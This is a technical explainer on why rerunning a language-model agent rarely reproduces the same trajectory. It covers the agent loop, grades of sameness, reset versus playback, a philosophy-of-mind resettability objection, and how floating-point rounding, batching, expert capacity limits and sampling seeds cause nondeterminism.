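# Exact replay of language-model agents: inference nondeterminism and environment drift

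## What an exact rerun of an agent would require

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a text, writes an action such as a command or a web search, receives the result as more text, and continues until the task ends or someone stops it. Programmers use such agents to repair software, and companies use them to answer customers and query databases. Because anyone can copy and restart software, it seems natural to assume that restarting an agent from the same point will repeat exactly what it did. Engineers rely on this assumption when they debug agents, as do researchers when they compare them. The assumption also plays a part in an argument from the philosophy of mind about whether such agents are in a world in the way a living body is.

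Suppose a developer twice gives a coding agent the same files and the same report of a date function that crashes on 29 February. The first time, the agent opens the file with the function, changes one comparison, runs the tests and stops when they pass. The second time, it reads the existing tests, writes a new one for leap years, rewrites the whole function, runs the tests and stops when they pass. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, opens with a similar example, in which a coding agent given the same issue may inspect different files, generate different tests or choose a different design.

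Both runs fixed the bug, but the patches differ, so a reviewer would have to read both. Whether the developer got the same run again depends on what counts as the same and how much changed between them.

### Tokens, context and the agent loop

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, spaces) from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The context is the full sequence of tokens the model receives for one call. For the coding agent, it holds the standing instructions from the agent's maker, the bug report, descriptions of the available tools, and any files and test results gathered so far. From the context, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding procedure uses the scores to pick one token and appends it to the context, and the model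 computes scores again. A 500-token reply therefore takes 500 choices, each of which depends on all the earlier ones.

Around this token loop runs the agent loop. Hydari and Iqbal write the agent's state before round $r$ as

$$S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, \mathsf{Tools}_r, E_r).$$

The five parts are, in order, what the user wants done ($G$), the conversation so far ($C_r$), stored notes and retrieved passages ($M_r$), the tools on offer ($\mathsf{Tools}_r$) and the environment ($E_r$), which covers files, databases, web pages and the clock. The model never sees all of this. The agent's program assembles a context from it, and the model and the decoding procedure turn that context into an output $Y_r$. The program then parses the output into an action, $A_r = \mathrm{Parse}(Y_r)$. The environment returns an observation, $O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r)$, and the program updates the state from all of these.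 One round is thus

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1},$$

and a run, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of outputs and observations from the start of the task to its end. The observation depends on $E_r$ as well as on the action. "Run the tests" is the same command on both occasions, but what comes back depends on the files, the installed libraries and how busy the machine is.

If the decoding procedure samples, the output $Y_r$ depends on chance. Hydari and Iqbal describe this step in two ways. Seen from outside, the output is a draw from a probability distribution, $Y_r \sim D_\lambda(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r))$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and $\lambda$ for the decoding settings. But computers normally sample with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output only looks random. If $R_r$ is the generator's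 internal state, the same step becomes $Y_r = D_\lambda(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r), R_r)$, an ordinary function of its inputs, provided that the underlying numerical computation is also deterministic.

### What has to stay fixed

Exact repetition is therefore possible in principle, as Hydari and Iqbal show with a short induction. They consider two copies of a model with the same weights, tokenizer, decoding code, random generator state and context, and assume that equal contexts produce equal scores. Both copies then compute the same probabilities, draw the same random number and pick the same token. After each copy appends that token, their contexts and generator states still match, so the same argument applies to the next token.

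The same inductive reasoning applies to rounds of the agent loop as to tokens. Identical outputs produce identical actions if the parser is the same. Identical actions produce identical observations if the environment is in the same state and responds the same way. Identical observations then produce identical next states. If any of these conditions fails, even once, the rest of the run is no longer guaranteed to match the original, though it still may.

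Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation into six layers. The table lists what an exact rerun has to hold fixed at each layer.

| Layer | What can differ between runs | What an exact rerun holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Temperature and other sampling settings, pseudo-random draws | Sampling settings, state of the random generator, order in which the program uses the draws |
| Model computation and serving | Model version, numerical precision, low-level routines, batch composition | Weights, serving software, hardware, the other requests in the batch |
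| State and context construction | Retrieved passages, memory, prompt assembly, list of tools | Every token of the context, in order |
| Parsing and orchestration | Parser rules, validation, retries, fallbacks, timeouts | Parser version, retry rules, timing |
| Tool and environment response | Databases, web pages, files, clock, replies from people | Every tool response, including the time of day |
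| Workflow consequence | The accumulated effect of the layers above | Nothing further |

An exact rerun must reproduce the model's whole context, which is harder than repeating the user's prompt because the context also includes text the user never typed. If the agent's program inserts the current date, or a search index returns the same passages in a new order, the model receives a different input and may give a different answer.

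An exact rerun would also require the same batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A server with many customers batches their requests, and the make-up of the batch can shift a request's scores slightly through rounding. A developer who rents access to a model cannot see the other customers' requests or recreate the batch. Hydari and Iqbal therefore say that a seed, the number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random draws, usually cannot remove this source of variation in a managed service. People who run their own servers may be able to control at least some of it.

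Parsers and settings also cause problems, probably more often than people notice. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined 2,957 recorded runs of models on invented compliance and data-repair cases. Whenever the experiment's program could not extract a permitted decision from the model's text, it filled in a default label, which looks the same in the logs as a label the model wrote. Some of the repeatability in those records may therefore come from the parser. The logs also listed temperature zero, the setting at which the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, for calls to Anthropic's models, but the program had sent no temperature, so the provider's default applied. Khatchadourian recommends recording both the requested settings and the settings actually sent, which seems wise.

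Finally, the clock can make a rerun differ in several ways. The context may include the date. Observations may include times too, since many test runners print how many seconds the tests took. The coding agent could make identical edits in two runs and still read "0.41s" in one and "0.43s" in the other, so the next contexts would differ. Timing can also change the course of a run without appearing in any text, when a slow command hits a timeout that it narrowly avoided the time before.

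### Five grades of sameness

Few people who want "the same run again" need all of this. What they need depends on which of the following they mean.

1. Same bits: every number the model computes agrees down to the last binary digit. Engineers call such a computation bitwise reproducible.
2. Same tokens: the model's outputs and the environment's responses agree token for token. A rerun that achieves this is an exact rerun.
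3. Same actions: the agent issues the same calls with the same arguments in the same order, whatever it writes in between.
4. Same outcome: the run ends in the same result under some description, such as "the tests pass" or "the agent chose to escalate".
5. Same distribution over outcomes: over many runs, each outcome turns up with the same probability, even if no two runs match.

Each higher grade implies the one below it only under extra conditions. Identical bits give identical tokens if the decoding settings and the random state also match. Tokens can match even when the bits differ, because a score can change in its last digit without changing which token is selected. Identical tokens give identical actions if the parser is the same, though the coding agent could also describe its plan in different words and then issue the same command. Identical actions lead to the same outcome only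 if the environment responds in the same way.

An agent can reach the same decision in every run through different sequences of tool calls. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, Claude Sonnet 4 handled an invented trade record with a negative price three times and decided each time to quarantine it. In the first run, it looked up the exception, consulted past fixes twice, queried reference data and then called a simulated tool that escalates the case to a human. In the other two, it queried the reference data earlier, consulted past fixes three times and did not escalate. Across the 50 data-repair cases, the model made the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

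An agent can also repeat its sequence of tool names but reach a different decision. On the compliance cases, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, repeated the sequence on 46 of 50 cases but the decision on only 43. This does not quite show that the same actions led to different decisions, because the comparison covers only tool names. The records do not consistently preserve arguments and results, so the agent may have called the same tools with different arguments.

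The fifth grade of sameness is a property of a set-up, and no pair of runs can establish it. Khatchadourian illustrates this with an agent that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that $k$ independent runs all agree is $0.9^k + 0.1^k$, about 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The agent is equally variable in both cases, but eight runs leave more chances for the labels to differ. The study used eight runs per case for models on local machines and three for hosted ones, so its percentages can't be used to rank one group against the other. Someone who reports a benchmark score averaged over many runs claims only this fifth grade of sameness, which is enough for many purposes.

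### Reset, rerun and playback

The word "replay" covers several different operations, and much of the confidence that agents are repeatable seems to come from running them together.

A reset returns the environment, the agent's context, or both to an earlier stored state. In the notation above, it restores some or all of $S_r$, and a partial reset is easy to mistake for a full one. If the developer restores the old files but keeps the session open, $E_r$ goes back while the conversation $C_r$ still contains the failed attempt. If the developer opens a new session in the same folder, $C_r$ goes back while the files keep the changes from that attempt. The choice of earlier state also matters. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, reports that returning an agent to an ideally chosen earlier state improved its performance compared with simply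 resetting the environment. A reset restores only what someone stored, so restoring the developer's laptop does not unsend an email. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that external services, permissions and irreversible transactions can take options away from a digital agent too.

A rerun starts from the same state and runs the model and tools again. Resetting to that state makes a rerun possible but does not guarantee its outcome. The developer with the leap-year bug reset the state correctly and still got a different run.

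Playback uses recorded outputs in place of some or all of the original computation. If a program plays back everything, including the model's outputs, the result matches the original token for token. This is useful for finding out what happened, but it is not evidence that the model would do the same again.

It is common to combine playback with a rerun. Khatchadourian uses "replay" to mean a repeated execution under stated conditions, and distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools afresh, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or fixed rules for answering tool calls. A frozen environment still computes its answers, so using one is a rerun after a reset. If the experimenter supplies a list of recorded answers instead, the tool results are played back while the model is rerun. This fails if the agent makes a call it did not make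 the first time, unless the experimenter has decided beforehand how to handle unmatched calls. The review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes a system called Shepherd, in which a supervising agent can revert an execution to an earlier state, fork it, edit it and replay it from there without losing the original record.

### 4E cognition and the resettability objection

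Resets and reruns also matter to the debate about 4E cognition, a family of views on which thinking is more than computation inside a head. The four Es are embodied, embedded, enacted and extended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes three of them. On the embodied view, the whole body and its ways of sensing and moving shape cognition. On the embedded view, mental processes sit within particular physical, social and cultural environments that constrain them. On the extended view, a notebook that someone reliably consults can count as part of that person's memory. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) describes the enactive view, which treats perception as active, skilful engagement with the world, in which an agent perceives by acting and by understanding how its actions shape its experience.

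A language-model agent can look like a candidate for some of this because it acts, reads the results, adjusts, and keeps notes in files. *Noosemia* (2025) argues that such agents follow a loop much like the perception-action loops of cognitive science, that their limits are technical rather than fundamental, and that they will align with 4E cognition as they gain tools, memory and better coupling to their environments. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, argues that virtual bodies can help support cognition just as physical bodies do. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent grounded in a digital environment could have everything intelligence requires without having a body.

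The resettability objection is a reply to claims of this sort. The version below is a reconstruction that combines points from several authors, none of whom asserts the whole objection.

1. An agent is situated in its world as a living body is only if its acts have lasting consequences for it: they close off some possibilities for good, and whether the agent continues at all depends partly on them.
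2. Whoever runs a digital environment can undo an episode in it, by returning the environment and the agent's context to an earlier stored state.
3. From that stored state, the same operator can make the same episode happen again, as often as desired. (This is the premise that uses repeatability.)
4. If someone can undo an episode and make it happen again at will, then nothing in the episode has lasting consequences for the agent.
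5. Therefore an agent in a digital environment is not situated in its world as a living body is.

The fullest source for premise 1 is Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They note that when agents are trained by reward in the usual way, a terminal state only ends an episode, and the agent and its environment then restart. A mortal agent also faces terminal states that leave it no way to continue and from which no external reset rescues it. They treat irreversibility short of death as a matter of degree, measured by the time and energy needed to undo a change. Putting the lid back on a glass jar, for example, takes far less of both than repairing a shattered jar. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, make the related demand that an agent's own continuation be at stake in what it does, and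 they tested what a reset takes away. They built a simulated agent whose choice of words affected whether a partner would protect its body. The agent's words altered its own future when damage persisted, but when they reset the body, its words still influenced the partner and no longer affected its survival.

Premise 2 is close to common knowledge among engineers. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists environments that are easy to copy and reset among the reasons digital agents have succeeded, and contrasts them with the irreversibility robots face.

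The nearest source for premise 3 is *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He calls AI "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible" and infers that in some sense it never really commits to anything. He makes a similar point in *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, where he counts being impossible to reset and rerun as an advantage humans have over machines.

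The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus anticipated Premise 4 in *Kierkegaard on the Internet* (1996), where he compared the internet to a simulator that captures "everything but the risk". He reads Kierkegaard as saying that choice becomes arbitrary and meaningless when people can revoke every commitment without consequences.

None of these authors should be held responsible for the conclusion. Dreyfus was writing about people who use the internet. Aaronson was asking why anyone would treasure a poem or picture made by a machine, not arguing for or against 4E cognition, and he concedes that his point is in a sense completely unfair to AIs. Christov-Moore and colleagues think a simulation could meet their conditions if someone built it to do so, and Chen and Chen think the same of theirs.

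Premise 3 also doesn't specify how closely two runs must match to count as "the same episode." Read strictly, the phrase means an exact rerun, token for token. But Aaronson's own example is the refresh button, which produces a completely different work on the same subject. That requires a reset and a rerun, but the rerun doesn't have to match the original.

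## How rounding and batching change a model's numbers

An exact rerun requires the model to compute the same scores from the same context. On most servers it often doesn't, even when the weights, prompt and settings are unchanged, because of how computers add numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. After each addition, the hardware rounds the result to that number of digits. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$, unlike in ordinary arithmetic, because the hardware rounds different intermediate sums.

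A decimal example with three significant digits shows how the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a program adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4, rounding to the nearest value after each addition. From left to right, each step gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, so the total is 1000. In pairs, 1000 + 4 again rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. Pairing happens to come closer to the exact total of 1012 here, but a program can legitimately use either order.

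*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a sum in BF16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 rounds back to 1.0, and so does then adding 0.0027. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding that to 1.0 rounds up to about 1.0078. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same result for this sum, though not for every sum.

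A longer sum can be added in more orders. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He takes four numbers ranging from $10^{-10}$ to 1 and their negatives, shuffles the eight numbers 10,000 times, and adds them up after each shuffle. The exact total is always zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

### How the batch sets the order

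A language model's computation consists largely of sums. The model represents each token as a vector of thousands of numbers, and multiplying that vector by a matrix of weights means adding up thousands of products for every number in the result. Each of these sums is a reduction, an operation that combines many numbers into one. The GPU program that performs it, called a kernel, has to divide the work among many cores, and the best division depends on how much work there is.

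*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that sums rows of four numbers on two cores. If the batch contains only one row, $[a, b, c, d]$, the kernel splits it so that neither core sits idle. One core computes $a+b$, the other computes $c+d$, and the kernel adds the two results. If the batch contains four rows, there are enough to keep both cores busy, so each core adds whole rows from left to right. If the first row is $[1000, 4, 4, 4]$ and each sum is rounded to three significant digits, the row's total is 1010 when it is alone in the batch and 1000 when it is one of four.

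Servers usually use continuous batching, which admits new requests and removes finished ones between tokens. On a busy server, the batch size may therefore change many times during a single reply.

### The dispute over the cause

Researchers agree about the rounding. They have disagreed about why the order of addition should differ between two runs of the same request.

Yuan and colleagues describe a reduction over values $v_1, \dots, v_n$ as

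$$v_{\pi(1)} \oplus v_{\pi(2)} \oplus \dots \oplus v_{\pi(n)},$$

where $\oplus$ is the rounded operation and thread scheduling determines the permutation $\pi$. A GPU runs many threads at once, and which of them finishes first can vary. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it is ready, an operation called an atomic add, then the order of arrival becomes the order of addition. The same program could then return different bits on the same input every time.

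Thinking Machines Lab quotes this argument from Yuan and colleagues but argues that it does not describe language-model servers. Atomic adds do have this effect, but a typical forward pass (the computation from the context to the scores) uses none. There are usually enough rows for each core to compute whole sums. When there aren't, the cores can store their partial sums separately, and a further step can add them in a fixed order with little loss of speed. Avoiding atomic adds slows the backward pass of attention much more, but only training uses that pass.

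Two short tests show that a GPU can repeat a calculation exactly, yet give a different result for the same row when the number of rows changes. In the first, a GPU multiplied two random 2,048 by 2,048 matrices of BF16 numbers, repeated the multiplication 1,000 times, and got identical results every time. The second test multiplied the first row of a 2,048-row matrix by another matrix, then multiplied the whole matrix and took the first row of the result. The two answers would be equal in exact arithmetic, but their entries differed by as much as 1669.25. Repeating the test on the same hardware and software should give the same difference.

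That figure looks worse than it is because the matrices held values from −1,000 to 1,000. Each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products, some of them near a million in size, and the positive and negative products largely cancel. The rounding errors grow with the large running totals, not with the small final sum. Still, the two tests together distinguish two properties that are often both called "deterministic". Let a kernel $F_n$ take a batch of $n$ rows, $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and return one result per row.

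- Run-to-run determinism: $F_n(X)$ has the same bits every time the kernel processes the same batch $X$.
- Batch invariance: a row's result does not depend on the rest of the batch. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, $x_i = x'_j$ implies $F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$ for all batch sizes $n, m$ and positions $i, j$.

The matrix multiplication passed the first test and failed the second. A server built from such kernels produces the same outputs if it receives exactly the same requests in the same batches, but each customer controls only their own requests. The load from other customers determines the batch size, which determines the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab adds that servers on ordinary processors or on TPUs, Google's AI chips, have the same problem.

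Later work mostly supports this account. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) agree in *LLM-42* that the kernels in a forward pass use no atomic reductions, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) calls such reductions possible but uncommon. The most direct check is in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which obtained identical bits from identical inputs when the GPU model, the software, the compressed number format and its kernel, and the division of the model among GPUs were all fixed. It traced an exception to a kernel that used atomic adds to unpack compressed weights. Some older matrix-multiplication kernels also use atomic adds, so forward passes typically avoid them, but not always.

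The scheduling explanation has persisted anyway. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) attributes changes in the order of operations to concurrent processes and thread scheduling. But its experiments vary the batch on each GPU by running a test question alongside 1, 3, 7 or 15 randomly chosen others, and it names batch size as the factor that induces the differences. Yuan and colleagues likewise compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, not across repeats of one combination. These measurements fit the batch explanation at least as well as the scheduling one.

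The disagreement matters for replay. If the batch is the main cause, a developer on a private machine with no other users can usually repeat a computation by sending the same requests in the same batches, which would not be reliable if scheduling were the main cause.

### Where the batch gets in

The reductions in a language model sit in three kinds of operation, and a server that uses several GPUs adds a fourth.

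Normalisation is the simplest case. At several points the model rescales each token's vector to keep its numbers in a manageable range. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries, which requires summing thousands of numbers. Each token's vector is one row of the batch. With plenty of rows, each core handles complete rows, so going from 200 rows to 2,000 doesn't change the order of addition within a row. With fewer rows than cores, a kernel built for speed splits each row's sum across several cores, which does change that order.

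Matrix multiplication has more ways to change the order of addition. Kernels cut the output into tiles and give each tile to a core. If the output is 1,024 by 1,024 and the tiles are 128 by 128, there are only 64 tiles, too few to use all the cores of a large GPU. To use more of them, a split-K kernel also cuts along $K$, the dimension being summed, so that several cores share each sum. GPUs also have tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, and instructions for different block sizes may add in different orders. For a single row, the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores.

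Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested how often batch size changes a result by computing one row at a range of batch sizes with NVIDIA's standard library. On two of three GPU types, the row's bits differed from its batch-of-one result at every larger batch size they tried. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that a request's bits were occasionally identical at neighbouring batch sizes.

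In attention, the model takes a weighted sum over the preceding tokens, so the sum gets longer as the context grows. The server stores the quantities needed for this sum, called keys and values, in a KV cache. While the model is writing, each request adds one token at a time, which gives the GPU few rows but very long sums to compute. Kernels therefore split the cache across cores. For example, a kernel may split a 1,000-token cache into four pieces of 250, one per core, but it may use fewer pieces if the GPU is busy with other requests. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *DETENT* that FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, sets both the number of pieces and the width of its tiles based on the batch. They expect splitting to matter most for agents, which accumulate long contexts and often finish with few requests running.

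Attention results also depend on how the server divides a single request. A server first processes the prompt, many tokens at a time (prefill), and then produces the reply token by token (decode). It may split a long prompt into chunks (chunked prefill) or skip the start of a prompt that is already cached from an earlier request (prefix caching). Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that adds in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, the cached tokens take three blocks and the new ones take two, for a total of five. If all 128 tokens are processed together, they fill four blocks, so the sums are grouped and rounded differently.

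This affects anyone who resumes an agent from a stored transcript. In the original run, the model wrote its replies token by token, with tool results arriving in between. When the developer loads the transcript into a new session, the server may process all of it as one long prompt. Xin and colleagues give a small example in which a request that prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50 more will group its sums differently from one that prefills all 150. The stored keys and values may therefore differ even though the text is identical.

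When several GPUs share a model, each may compute part of a sum, and an operation called all-reduce adds the parts together. Servers choose the all-reduce method by the number of bytes the batch has to send, so a request's result can again depend on the rest of its batch. In the ring method, data pass around a circle of GPUs, and the order of addition depends on where a number sits in the transmitted block, so moving a request to another place in the batch can change its result. Adding the parts in a fixed tree order avoids this.

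Gond et al. and Zhao et al. each tabulate how the kernels in their own systems behave. A kernel is position-invariant if moving a row within a batch $X$ of fixed size $n$ leaves the row's result unchanged, that is, if $F_n(PX) = P F_n(X)$ for every reordering $P$.

| Operation | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | No | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication (standard NVIDIA library) | No | Yes |
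| Attention with a split cache | No | No |
| Attention without splitting | Yes | Yes |
| Ring all-reduce | No | No |
| Fixed-tree all-reduce | Yes | Yes |

The results of RMSNorm and standard matrix multiplication can change with the size of the batch, but not with a request's position in it. Stream-K, another matrix multiplication method, does depend on position because it divides the sums differently for different parts of the output.

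Even a server made entirely of batch-invariant kernels can produce results that vary with load. Two kernels may each give stable results but round the same sum differently, so results can change if the server uses one when it is quiet and the other when it is busy. Xin and colleagues found that reading the source code does not reveal which alternatives agree. On one model, two tile widths for attention disagreed on 31 of 32 log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens). On another, 18 settings for a different operation matched the comparison setting bit for bit.

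They also tested whole servers. Each test ran a request in a reference batch and again in the same or an altered batch, then checked whether the bits of the first 16 output log-probabilities matched. With standard settings, the serving program SGLang failed 9 of 26 tests with Llama-3.1-70B and 5 of 26 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Another serving program, vLLM, failed 19 of the 24 tests that applied to it with the Llama model but only 2 of 23 with the Qwen model, so the number of failures depended a good deal on the pairing of model and software. These differences can also change the wording of answers. When the team changed only the load on SGLang, the Qwen model's wording changed on 790 of 1,319 school-level mathematics problems.

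### Number formats and hardware

The fewer digits a format keeps, the more each rounding can change a number. After the leading 1, BF16 keeps 7 binary digits, FP16 (another 16-bit format) keeps 10, and FP32 keeps 23, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078, 0.001 and 0.0000001 respectively. Both 16-bit formats round 1.00012 to 1.0. Yuan and colleagues found that the probability of the model's top token varied most across their 12 configurations in BF16, clearly less in FP16, and almost not at all in FP32.

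Higher precision makes the differences between GPUs much smaller but doesn't remove their cause. Cooper and colleagues ran the same models on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU, the A100, the L40S and the H100, and tracked the gap between the two highest logits. In BF16, the gap shifted by a median of 0.063 from one type of GPU to another. In FP32, the median shift fell to between 0.00002 and 0.00004, but the gap still matched to the last bit at no more than about 4% of positions. Unless the programmer disables TF32, NVIDIA's GPUs often use that format for nominally 32-bit multiplications, first rounding the inputs to about the precision of FP16.

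Different types of GPU give different results for two reasons. The software uses different kernels for different chips, and the tensor cores themselves handle intermediate digits in ways that NVIDIA does not document and that change between generations. Cooper and colleagues ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications with identical inputs on their three GPUs, and none gave the same bits on all three. Where two GPUs' results differed, 88% to 99% of the numbers were different, though by less than five millionths of the result's overall scale. The discrepancy is not inevitable, because the simpler arithmetic units on the same chips follow a published standard and do give matching results.

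Some software chooses its kernels by timing several candidates on the machine and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on one device and got a different winner for one of nine matrix shapes, because timing noise changed the ranking of candidates with similar speeds. Restarting a server that tunes itself this way could therefore change its arithmetic, even if the hardware, software version and requests stayed the same.

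The number of GPUs matters when individual sums are split between them. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and produces one partial sum. Reproducing the result therefore requires controlling the order of addition both within each GPU and between GPUs, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each GPU a run of complete layers, so the GPUs only pass results along. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that spreading a model over one, two or four A100s this way did not harm reproducibility. When a model is divided between GPUs and CPUs, differences in how the two round intermediate results also affect the numbers, according to *IsoMoE* (2026).

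Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. They conjecture that small batches need more sequential steps, which accumulate error. The split sums used for small batches could also explain the effect of batch size.

### When other people's requests enter the calculation

The differences described so far would disappear if computers added numbers exactly. In these cases, other requests matter only through the number of tokens and how the server groups them. As Gond and colleagues stress, the values belonging to one request never enter another's sums. But some servers run models in which requests do affect each other's values, and exact arithmetic would not remove the resulting differences.

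One case arises in mixture-of-experts models. These replace some of the large matrices in each layer with a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. If many tokens want the same expert, that expert holds up the others, so some systems cap the number it accepts. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) gives code for one such rule. The cap is

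$$C = \left\lfloor \gamma \, \frac{N k}{E} \right\rfloor,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $k$ the number of experts each token selects, $E$ the number of experts and $\gamma$ a factor that allows some slack. Each expert keeps the $C$ tokens with the highest router scores and drops the rest, which go without that expert's contribution.

With eight tokens, four experts, one expert per token and $\gamma = 1$, each expert accepts two tokens. Suppose a token from the coding agent is routed to expert 1 with a score of 0.6. The expert accepts it if the other two tokens routed there score 0.9 and 0.5, but drops it if they score 0.9 and 0.7. The agent's request is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the text that two other users sent. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) formally describes a model with such limits as a function of the whole batch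 of sequences rather than of one sequence.

Other rules drop different tokens. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes experts that fill up in order, so tokens late in a sequence are dropped more often. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that drop rates of about 15% are common with 16 to 32 experts, and that rates exceed 40% in some layers with hundreds of experts. It studied image models, so these rates may not carry over to language-model servers.

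Capacity limits are a design choice that saves computation and memory. Raising the cap until no tokens are dropped can take much more of both: *MegaBlocks* (2022) cites models that needed a factor $\gamma$ as high as 11. A server can also route tokens without any cap. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists both routing and capacity limits as ways in which a token comes to depend on its neighbours, but of the two, the cap creates the mathematical dependence. If each token simply goes to its own highest-scoring experts, other requests don't enter into the calculation, although a rounding difference can still send a token to another expert when two scores are nearly tied. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, passed every test by Xin and colleagues once they controlled the kernels and the choice among them.

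The other case comes from compressing numbers to save time. In FP8, an 8-bit format, a server divides the intermediate numbers by a scale so that they fit the format's narrow range. Under dynamic per-tensor scaling, it computes one scale from all the numbers in the operation, which come from every request in the batch. One request can therefore change how the server rounds another's numbers. Suppose a simplified format can store only whole numbers from −100 to 100, and the server sets the scale so that the largest number becomes 100. If that number is 10, the scale is 0.1, and the server stores a 3.4 from the agent's request as 34 and converts it back to 3.4. If another request contains a 50, the scale becomes 0.5, and the server turns the agent's 3.4 into 6.8, rounds it to 7 and converts it back to 3.5.

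This is also a rounding problem, but the size of the rounding step depends on another customer's numbers, so fixing the order of addition does not remove it. Xin and colleagues therefore exclude it from the problems their system solves. They say that FP8 serving needs either a separate scale for each token or scales fixed in advance. Capacity limits likewise require a change to the routing rule, because a kernel that adds in a fixed order still omits any token that the expert has dropped. Without such changes, an operator who wanted an exact rerun would have to restore the other customers' original requests, not just a batch of the same size.

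## How temperature, seeds and near-ties decide the next token

Small differences in a model's scores prevent an exact rerun only if they make the decoder pick a different token. This depends on how close the top scores are, the temperature and, if the decoder samples, the random draw.

### From scores to a token

The decoder turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, the token's probability at temperature $T$ is

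$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The exponentials are all positive, so dividing each by their sum gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. The lower the temperature, the larger the gaps between the scores and the more probability the leading token gets.

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, each of which they treat as a single token for simplicity. They keep the scores fixed and change only the temperature.

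| Token | Score | Probability at $T=0.5$ | At $T=1$ | At $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score, so this agent would always look up the order. The softmax formula would divide by zero at $T=0$, so programs usually treat a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding. If two tokens tie exactly for the highest score, programs usually pick the one that comes first in the vocabulary, so even a tie has a fixed result.

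A sampling decoder can lay the token probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draw a pseudo-random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and pick the token whose stretch of the line contains $u$. This is the token with the smallest index $i$ for which $p_1 + \dots + p_i > u$. At $T=1$, the token for looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637, and the token for escalating covers 0.637 to 0.839, so the agent escalates the case if $u = 0.70$. At $T=0.5$, the first stretch extends to 0.869, and the agent looks up the order with the same $u$.

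Many decoders shorten the list of candidates before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

### What a seed fixes

The probabilities and $u$ together determine the token. Two matched copies of a model with the same seed therefore write the same text even at a temperature above 0.

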